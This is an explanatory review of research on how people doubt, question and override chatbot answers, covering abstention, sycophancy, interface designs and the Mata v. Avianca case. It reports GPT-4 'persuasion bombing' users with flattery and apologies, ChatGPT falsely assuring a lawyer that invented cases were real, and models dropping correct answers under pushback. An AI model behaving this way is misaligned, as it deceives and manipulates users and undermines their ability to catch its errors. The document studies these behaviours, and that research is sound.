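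The researchers did ask people how hard each question was for the chatbot, which is fairly close to asking about doubt. People who thought a question was too hard for it were much less likely to agree with its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right, so much of their doubt was misplaced. But people gave the rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just disagreed with the chatbot.

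### Declining to answer

An AI that recognises some of its likely errors can withhold those answers instead of expressing uncertainty about them. Its users then have fewer wrong answers to detect, but they may change how they treat the answers it does give. To study this second effect, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group's AI answered two of the decisions with "No advice available." The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, but had chosen the two decisions at random.

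Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to it.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated financial expertise (top 30% or so) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups clearly responded differently, though the drop among people who rated themselves less expert could, taken alone, be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts, having an AI that sometimes declined to answer seems to have kept them from losing interest in its advice. When their own first answers were wrong, experts whose AI always advised took its advice 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined, the rate rose from 61 to 67 per cent.

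Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires experts because they have to keep comparing it with their own judgement. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to give advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But in the researchers' statistical model, this reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of increased acceptance, so other factors probably contribute. They found no sign that abstention had made experts more confident in the advice.

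All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results show a change in how readily people accepted advice but can't show whether they would still have rejected wrong advice.

Accepting an AI's answers more readily is reasonable if the AI is more likely to decline questions it would get wrong. Suppose an AI would be right 900 times out of 1,000, and it declines to answer 60 of the 100 questions it would get wrong and 90 of the 900 it would get right. The 850 answers it gives are then about 95 per cent correct. If the user from the earlier calculation is equally good at spotting the remaining errors, the chance that an answer she doubts is correct rises from 69 to about 83 per cent, so she should override less often. But the AI in the experiment declined at random, so its remaining advice was no more reliable, yet the self-rated experts became more willing to accept it.

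## What happens when users question the model

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask the chatbot about it. For example, a traveller who is given a museum's Monday hours but half remembers that it is closed on Mondays can type "Are you sure?" without leaving the page. The chatbot might defend the hours it gave her, concede that the museum is closed, work through the question again, or send her to an outside source such as the museum's website.

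When a user questions a chatbot's answer, its defence or retraction is informative only if the chatbot reacts differently when it is wrong than when it is right. For the user in the earlier calculation, a doubted answer has a 31 per cent chance of being wrong. The table shows what she should think after questioning each of three invented chatbots.

| Chatbot | Defends correct answers | Defends wrong answers | Chance the answer was wrong, after a defence | Chance the answer was wrong, after a retraction |
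|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 95% | 95% | 31% | 31% |
| Pliable | 30% | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| Discerning | 90% | 50% | 20% | 69% |

If a chatbot rarely changes its answer when questioned, its confident defence is weak evidence that the answer is right. An apology from a chatbot that gives in easily is equally weak evidence that the answer was wrong. Users seldom know how often their chatbot changes its answers under questioning, so they tend to judge its reply by how convincing it sounds.

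### Defending the answer

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of such defences by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. In the study, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and GPT-4's replies, then classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

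When consultants asked for a justification or pointed out an inconsistency, GPT-4 kept its recommendation and added statistics to support it. If they pressed further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After still more questions, GPT-4 used a wider range of tactics, including claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport. In some replies it apologised for errors but played them down. In others it told the consultant "You are correct in your assessment" or used "we" as though the two were partners. The researchers call this persuasion bombing.

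Researchers who studied consultants using GPT-4 concluded that the harder the consultants pushed, the harder it defended its answer. But the consultants decided for themselves how long to keep pushing. Someone who got a satisfactory correction had no reason to ask again, so the longest exchanges would contain the most stubborn replies even if repeated questioning had no effect. Randomly assigning people to challenge an answer once or several times would show whether repeated questioning makes GPT-4 more stubborn.

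Randazzo warns that users may be persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Walsh reports what GPT-4 wrote but not which brand the consultants finally chose, so it is unclear how many gave in. The total number of consultants is also unclear. Stackpole (2026) puts it at 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. If 244 consultants did the task and 72 of them challenged GPT-4, most never questioned it.

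Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, that the business case may not have a correct answer, and that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. The second objection is the most serious. If two brands are equally good investments, a model that sticks to its choice may be doing nothing wrong, and the researchers can't measure how much more often it defends bad answers than good ones. Still, flattery and apologies are no reason to prefer either brand.

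The age of the model matters less, at least for how persuasive a defence can be. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it supplied more information faster. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes GPT-4 using the same tactic on the consultants, flooding them with data they had not asked for. But the AI in the four experiments was competing to persuade people, so its success doesn't show that newer models will do the same when a user merely questions an answer.

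A false argument can also be as persuasive as a true one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did those who heard the case against it.

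### A lawyer who asked if his cases were real

In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research a court filing, and it invented several court decisions, including one called Varghese. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records that Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and in the Federal Reporter, a published series of court decisions.

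Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. In May 2023 he presented it as the reason he had been misled, which implied that he had asked before submitting the cases. In June he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions on 4 May. By then, he said, he "highly suspected" that Varghese was not real, and ChatGPT's assurance confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith, but did not decide when Schwartz had asked.

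By either account, Schwartz had better evidence than ChatGPT's answers well before May. The invented cases first appeared in a filing on 1 March. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. In April Judge Castel ordered copies, and Schwartz understood that the judge had not found them either. Schwartz had also looked for Varghese without success. He still prepared an affidavit, dated 25 April, that gave the court excerpts of the invented decisions. At the hearing he said he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." Castel found that Schwartz had known of facts pointing to a high probability that Varghese did not exist, and had consciously avoided confirming it. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, their firm and the colleague who signed the filings.

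ChatGPT's false assurance included a way to check it. The firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, but Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. The citation ChatGPT had given for Varghese belonged to a different case. Schwartz's failed search had therefore given the right result, but he explained it away. ChatGPT may not be solely to blame for this, because after 1 March Schwartz could not admit the error without admitting that he had already cited invented cases to a court.

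### Giving way

Models can also abandon a correct answer because a user questions it. Researchers usually study this as sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user. But changing an answer can also correct a mistake, so *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They could write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer. The limits in the table are in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

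| Model and questions | Reply limit | Correct at first | Correct answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exam questions | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general exam questions | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam questions | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam questions | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
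| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, science questions | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When the Qwen models had room to reason, they corrected far more of their wrong answers, while the share of correct answers they dropped changed much less. The measure d′ can also describe how well a model's retractions separate its wrong answers from its correct ones. For Qwen3-4B on the exam questions, d′ is at least 0.2 with short replies and at least 0.9 with long ones. The true values are probably higher, because the table leaves out cases in which the model replaced one wrong answer with another. A retraction was therefore fairly good evidence of a mistake after a long reply but very weak evidence after a short one.

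A user who accepts whatever the model says last gains or loses accuracy according to a simple formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenging the model raises its accuracy if a is below c / (c + k), where a is the share of first answers that are correct, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of correct answers that it drops. For Qwen3-4B, this break-even point is about 76 per cent with long replies on the exam questions.

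This suggests that people should challenge only the answers they doubt. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and corrects wrong answers and drops right ones at the same rates as Qwen3-4B. A user who challenged every answer would lose about 8 points of accuracy. If she challenged only the answers she doubted, of which 69 per cent are correct, she would gain about 4 points on those answers. The gain depends on the model reacting to challenges on doubted answers as it does on the rest, and it might not, since the doubted answers may be to harder questions.

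The opening words of a reply don't reliably show whether a model has changed its answer. On the exam questions, OLMo-2 7B dropped about 20 per cent of its correct answers when it had room for a long reply. For 80 per cent of its correct answers, it opened with a concession such as "You're right" but then kept the answer.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using short factual questions. Saying "I think that's wrong" made models drop correct answers but almost never led them to correct wrong ones. In one test, Tran used 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked to answer again. Repeating the request corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the wording.

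The two results are probably compatible. Lee's models chose from four options and had space to work through the question, so they could find a mistake in their reasoning. Tran's had to recall a name or a fact, usually in a brief reply, and more thinking can't produce a fact that a model doesn't have. The traveller's question about museum hours also depends on recall. If the chatbot can't look the hours up, asking again is unlikely to help, and getting the same hours in a new chat adds little evidence that they are right.

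Suggesting an answer to the model has its own risk, because Tran's models also switched from correct answers to plausible wrong ones when the user named them. If the traveller asks "Isn't it closed on Mondays?" and the chatbot agrees, it may only be repeating her suggestion. Experimenters also have to distinguish between suggesting a different answer and only doubting the model's. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that one test in the sycophancy benchmark SycEval names a wrong answer, while the test it is compared with only says that the model is wrong.

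The tone of the challenge also matters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Models backed down more often when the challenge was aggressive, so users may get more retractions simply by being forceful.

Lee and Tran used small or older models, but larger and newer ones also give way. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models wrong suggestions in three ways. Performance fell by an average of 34 per cent from the models' usual level when the suggestion included a mistaken justification written by another model, and by 11 and 7 per cent with the other two methods. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without the suggestions but were highly vulnerable to the mistaken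 justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash held up best.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in the reasoning of models that can interpret images, including Grok-4.2-Reasoning. Over several turns of conversation, sycophancy rates ranged across models from 27 to 96 per cent on questions about pathology images and from 7 to 54 per cent on visual mathematics problems. The rates vary so much that a user can't apply what she has learned about one model's retractions to another model, or even to another subject.

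Developers can't fix this just by making models less likely to change their answers. In a test that gave Qwen3-4B no room to reason, Lee altered the model's internal activity so that it stopped dropping correct answers, which it had done 6.1 per cent of the time. But it then corrected only 1.5 per cent of its wrong answers, down from 13.8 per cent, and its accuracy stayed the same. Telling the same model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

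### Replies that could help a user check

A more useful reply would help the user check for herself whether the answer is wrong. Lee and Tran tested models without anyone reading the replies, so support for most of the behaviours below comes from related experiments.

A chatbot can state what would show its answer to be wrong. It could tell the traveller, "If the museum's website lists Monday as closed, the hours I gave you are wrong." The traveller then has a check that takes a minute and knows in advance what the result would mean. Schwartz could explain away his failed search partly because ChatGPT had only told him where to find the case. If it had added that a citation leading to some other case would mean that Varghese was probably invented, the failure would have been harder to explain away, though someone determined to avoid the truth might still have managed it.

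The user also has to be able to carry out the check. A reference to Westlaw is little help to a firm without an account. The maze routes that changed colour at a wall and Theta's links to sources both helped people reject wrong answers, but they came with the first answer, before anyone had questioned it. Someone who has just asked "Are you sure?" already doubts the answer, so she may be more willing to open a link.

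A chatbot could also ask why the user doubts the answer, because she may have information it lacks, such as what the sign on the museum's door said last year. In Tran's experiments, a retrieved sentence containing the correct answer fixed 67 to 76 per cent of persistent errors, while a sentence without it fixed at most 12 per cent by Tran's main scoring method. But sentences without the answer also made models abandon up to 70 per cent of their correct answers, and a bad justification easily misled the models in the dice study. The chatbot therefore needs to check the user's reason against other evidence before accepting it. It should also ask without making her feel she has to justify her doubt, or a user with only a hunch may drop the subject.

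When the user's reason is mistaken, the chatbot needs to tell her so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) concludes that models tend to correct users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively. If the chatbot praises her question, concedes that hours can vary and then repeats the original hours, she might not know whether it has agreed with her.

The most direct evidence from studies of people is about what a model may say to defend its answer. Costello and colleagues found that telling models to provide only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracy theories. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, coached human experts could match the AI's persuasiveness only when it was limited to human reply speed and message length. A short, accurate defence should therefore be easier to resist when the answer is wrong. Limiting the reply could prevent the model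 from re-examining its answer properly, as it did with Lee's Qwen models. To avoid this, the model could reason at length out of sight and show the user only a brief reply.

Randazzo and colleagues recommend that companies use a second model to criticise the first one's output, alongside checks outside the chat. Walsh, who reports this advice, describes no test of it. How much a critic helps depends on how much more often it flags wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose it flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and 15 per cent of correct ones, and its mistakes are independent of the user's. If the user doubts an answer and the critic also flags it, the chance that the answer is wrong rises from 31 to 64 per cent. If the critic does not flag it, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

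A critic told to find fault with everything might object to 90 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of correct ones. Its objection would then leave the chance at 31 per cent, however good its arguments sounded. Like several chatbots that agree, a critic adds little if it relies on the same outdated source. It would be more useful if it looked up the museum's current hours and showed the traveller the page.

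## Interface designs that help people act on their doubts

A chatbot's reply to a challenge helps only users who voice their doubts. Designers can also change what people do before they see an answer, how they decide what to check, and what they have to click or type to reject the answer. Several of these designs reduce the number of wrong answers people follow, but some do so largely by making people reject more answers overall, including correct ones.

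### Giving doubt time to form

Doctors and pilots use checklists and required pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that designers have borrowed the idea for AI tools, where such measures are called cognitive forcing functions.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. For a quarter of the meals, the ingredient it suggested removing was not the main source of carbohydrate.

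In the ordinary versions, people saw this advice immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to click a button to see it, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48 per cent of the time with a forcing step and 64 per cent without one. They found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of these cases with a forcing step and 8 per cent without. People with no AI found it in 49 per cent, so the forcing steps recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

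Across all the meals, people were about as accurate with a forcing step as without one (57 per cent chose the right ingredient, against 56). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done a little worse when it was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72 to 67 per cent on those meals. By the same rough calculation, d′, which measures how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the steps probably did more than make people reject the AI's answers more often. The three steps did not differ reliably, and people tended to like a design less the better it protected them from the AI's mistakes.

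Having people answer before they see the AI's answer has since done badly in a more direct test. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the grades, family background and fee payments of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction alongside the student's record. The others made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then decided again.

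Spillner and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's prediction raised people's odds of following a wrong prediction by nearly 60 per cent (p = 0.001). The researchers suggest that people who had already put time into a choice were more open to the AI's input. The result rests on only four wrong predictions, and participants earned no bonus for accuracy, so it is too early to conclude that answering first usually increases overreliance.

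Like pay, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may help mainly when careful thought can reveal the mistake. People who look closely at a plate of food have a fair chance of spotting rice that the AI missed, but nothing in a student's record can settle whether she will graduate. Swaroop and colleagues' task about imaginary aliens was more like the meal task, and people who answered first followed fewer wrong recommendations.

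In the standard judge-advisor design, participants also answer before seeing the advice. If answering first changes how often people follow wrong advice, results from these experiments may not apply to a chatbot that answers straight away.

### Asking for a reason

Another way to slow people down is to make them explain each decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. The flawed ones recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the results, and an unsuitable structure.

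In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. About half of them also had to write a brief reason every time.

| What students had to do | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted all eight | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 65% | 81% | 31% | 0.5 |
| Accept or reject, with a reason | 41% | 86% | 16% | 1.3 |

This gain in discrimination is about as large as the one Shaw and Nave obtained with pay and feedback together. The students had to justify accepting a suggestion as well as rejecting it, which probably matters because they could not avoid the work by agreeing.

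The reasons students gave were often poor. Those who accepted a flawed suggestion mostly wrote something vague, such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's own case for the change. Those who rejected the illogical reading of results usually identified the mistake, but for many other rejections, students wrote only that the change was unnecessary. The requirement did not lead students to reject more of the sound suggestions, which suggests that they were not simply rejecting things to save effort.

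Extra time may explain some of the improvement. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions rose from two minutes to five. That is tolerable in a class exercise, but an office worker who had to write eight justifications for every document would soon paste in the same phrase each time, as some of these students did. Half of the suggestions were also flawed, so the extra effort caught far more mistakes than it would with a more accurate tool.

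### Telling people where the AI fails

People can't check everything, so they need to know which answers most need checking. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, proposed giving users short statements about the kinds of cases an AI handles badly. One of their examples is a notice that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53 per cent of the time. Such a notice can be shown just for the cases it applies to, unlike a general warning under every answer.

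They tested the idea with 225 people, who each did one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Each person labelled 30 items. One group worked alone, and another had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90 per cent accurate. A third group had the same AI, but ten of the 30 items came from two categories in which it did much worse, and for those items the screen also gave its accuracy in that category. (The group with the AI alone saw the same kinds of item without the notices.)

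The descriptions could improve people's accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes in the categories where it was weak, and they followed it more often elsewhere. They did not rate the AI as more or less trustworthy or helpful. The benefit varied with how obvious the AI's failures already were and with whether people could supply a better answer, since someone who learns that the AI often misidentifies a certain bird still has to identify it herself.

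A sensible user would aim for both effects. For the user in the earlier calculations, a doubted answer has a 69 per cent chance of being correct when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose she learns that a tenth of her questions are of a kind the AI gets right only 60 per cent of the time, which leaves it right on just over 93 per cent of the rest. A doubted answer then has a 27 per cent chance of being correct in the weak category and a 78 per cent chance outside it, so the same feeling of doubt calls for different actions in the two cases.

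Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping the descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and telling people what to do as well as when to worry. The traveller in Copenhagen might see a note beside the museum's hours saying that hours for small museums are often out of date, with a link to the museum's own page. The developer has to find these failures first, though, and revise the descriptions whenever a new model fails in new ways.

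### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

Accepting an AI's answer often takes one click, while rejecting it means finding and typing a better one. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, recommends familiar and easy ways to make corrections. It notes that choosing from specific alternatives offered by the software takes less effort than writing one's own. This advice seems reasonable, but it is not a test result.

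*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a design in which overriding the AI takes no more effort than accepting its answer. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", which participants marked as correct or incorrect. Half of them could give either answer with one click, while the other half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong.

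People who could override a figure with one click overrode more of the wrong figures, but also more of the correct ones, than people who had to type a correction. They handled 66 per cent of the figures correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those who had to type, and accuracy was the same in both groups in the researchers' fuller statistical model. Having to type therefore discouraged mistaken objections at least as much as justified ones, perhaps because people who must supply the right figure look for it and sometimes find that the AI had it right.

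The experiment somewhat favoured easy overrides, because four of the seven figures that counted towards these results were wrong. If the AI had usually been right, more of the additional overrides would have been of correct figures. Another of Beck and colleagues' findings, that people with unfavourable views of AI were more accurate, also depends on the high error rate. These people caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct figures, which improves accuracy only when the AI is often wrong.

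Making suggestions as easy to reject as to accept does not stop people from accepting them all, either. Tao and colleagues gave another 62 students a version modelled on commercial chatbots, in which they first chose whether to accept all eight suggestions, reject them all or accept some. About 32 per cent accepted all eight. Among the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, with accepting and rejecting taking the same number of clicks, 31 per cent still did.

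Designers may still have reason to remove obstacles to disagreeing with the AI. Typing one number takes little effort compared with getting a supervisor's approval, and removing a larger burden might do more to help people who have good reason to disagree, though this has yet to be tested.

### Getting someone else's opinion

A user who can't settle a doubt herself may want another opinion. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its answer for each review and got 15 right.

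In the first experiment, most of the 428 participants also saw another online worker's verdict on every review. Even when these workers mostly agreed with the AI, seeing their verdicts reduced the share of wrong AI verdicts that people followed by about 12 percentage points, but raised the share of correct AI verdicts that people rejected by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two changes roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not reliably change. At those rates, a second opinion on every question would improve decisions only if the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time. The results were much the same in a second experiment, whether the researchers attributed the extra opinions to people or to another AI.

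Lu and colleagues then gave people a button to request a second opinion, hoping they would press it mainly when the AI was wrong. Just over a third of them ever used it. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, those who used the button requested a second opinion on 47 per cent of the reviews the AI got right and 51 per cent of those it got wrong. If pressing the button was a sign of doubt, their doubts identified the AI's errors barely better than chance.

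Even so, these 31 people followed only 47 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61 per cent among people without the button who were matched to them on characteristics such as age and education, and they did not reject significantly more correct ones. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because people who choose to ask for a second opinion may be more careful in ways the matching missed. When the researchers compared everyone who had the button with everyone who did not, the button increased rejections of correct verdicts and did not reliably reduce overreliance.

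The second opinions in these experiments came from whichever worker the software happened to select. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, proposed choosing an expert who is likely to disagree with the AI. Their method suits an AI that has learned from the past judgements of several experts:

1. The AI makes its prediction about a new case.
2. The software estimates how that prediction would change if each expert's past judgements had counted for slightly more in training.
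3. It recommends the expert whose judgements would push the prediction furthest in the opposite direction, or nobody if none would.

They tried this on 98 medical images that six physicians had each rated for quality. On the images where the physicians disagreed with one another, the method found someone who disagreed with the AI 72 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which modelled each physician separately, did so 64 per cent of the time.

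No users took part, so it is unknown whether the method helps anyone make better decisions. It also responds to likely disagreement among experts, not to the user's own doubt. A designer could combine the two by offering the recommendation when a user hesitates or marks an answer as doubtful, but that is also untested. If the software picks a physician because she probably disagrees, her disagreement is weak evidence of an error because it was already expected. Her reasons might still be useful, and the user should know why the software chose her.

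An "unsure" or "refer" button would let people pass the decision to somebody else. Lu and colleagues' request button is only a partial test of this, because participants still had to decide for themselves. People may also not use such a button. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants could decline to answer but rarely did so once they had an AI's answer.

If people did use it, its value would depend heavily on how accurate the AI was. Suppose the user from the earlier calculations refers every answer she doubts to a colleague who is right in about 85 per cent of such cases. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, she refers 1,950 of every 10,000 answers, and 600 of those are wrong. The colleague does better on these cases than the AI, which got only 69 per cent of them right. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, she still refers 1,545 answers, but only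 60 of them are wrong. The colleague then has about four-fifths as many cases to check as before, and introduces more mistakes than she removes.

### Why more overrides are not the goal

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how counting overrides could mislead a designer. Its 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. For each car, they saw photographs, specifications and an AI's overall verdict, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on. The AI's verdict was right 75 per cent of the time.

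Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw two more verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs alone and one based on the specifications alone. Half of each group received a written explanation with every verdict.

| What participants saw | Overrode wrong advice | Overrode correct advice | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
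| Overall verdict and two separate verdicts | 36.3% | 27.9% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 40.0% | 28.2% | 0.32 | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each explained | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

The top and bottom rows show the two conditions compared at the start of the report. They differed mainly in how readily people overrode the AI. The group that caught the most errors made the worst decisions, and the group that caught the fewest made the best.

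Across all four groups, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. They decided correctly in 63.9 per cent of trials, and would have done so in 75 per cent if they had always followed the AI.

Seeing the separate verdicts led people to override the AI less often when the verdicts agreed, but barely changed their decisions when the verdicts conflicted. On cars where they agreed, people who saw the verdicts overrode 20 per cent of correct advice and 25 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 29 and 37.5 per cent among people who did not. But agreement between the two verdicts, which came from the same model, was no sign of accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or conflicted.

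*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment that gives a simpler example of harmful overrides. The treatment group followed the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group. The advice was 85 per cent accurate, but the answers participants gave in its place were right only about a quarter of the time. That gap of about 60 points explains why the treatment group's accuracy was 2.7 points lower (4.5 × 0.6).

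### A test for a new override control

Suppose a designer has built a one-click override and wants to know whether it helps people act on justified doubts. She could adapt the earlier design for measuring doubt and action separately:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and decide at random which ones the AI gets wrong for each participant, keeping its overall accuracy close to that of the real product.
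2. Assign participants at random to the existing control, the one-click override, or the one-click override with a link to evidence about the answer.
3. In each group, ask a random half of the participants how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong, after they have read it and before they can accept or reject it. Ask the other half nothing.
4. Record every override, every visit to the evidence, the time taken, and whether the final decision was right.

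She should not ask for people's own answers first unless the product will do so too, given what Spillner and colleagues found.

The table gives invented results for participants who were asked about their doubts. Of every 1,000 AI answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Participants doubt 120 of the correct answers and 120 of the wrong ones, and override only answers they doubt. When they reject a wrong answer, their replacement is right 70 per cent of the time.

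| Control | Wrong answers overridden | Correct answers overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing control | 48 | 48 | 78.6% |
| One-click override | 96 | 96 | 77.1% |
| One-click override with evidence | 96 | 24 | 84.3% |

As the designer intended, the one-click override leads people to act on twice as many of their doubts and reject twice as many wrong answers, but they make slightly worse decisions than before. They drop most of their mistaken doubts and keep the justified ones only when they also see the evidence.

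The ratings of doubt would also help her see why overrides had increased. If the new button helps people act on doubts they already had, the extra overrides should come mostly from answers they had rated as doubtful. If people also start to override answers they thought were right, they may be clicking the button just because it is there.

In the invented results above, participants who were asked the question overrode 48 per cent of wrong answers with the one-click override, compared with 24 per cent without it. If the increase is only from 20 to 22 per cent among participants who were not asked, most of the effect depends on the question. The designer would then have to include the question in the product too, and find out whether people still answer it thoughtfully after a few weeks.
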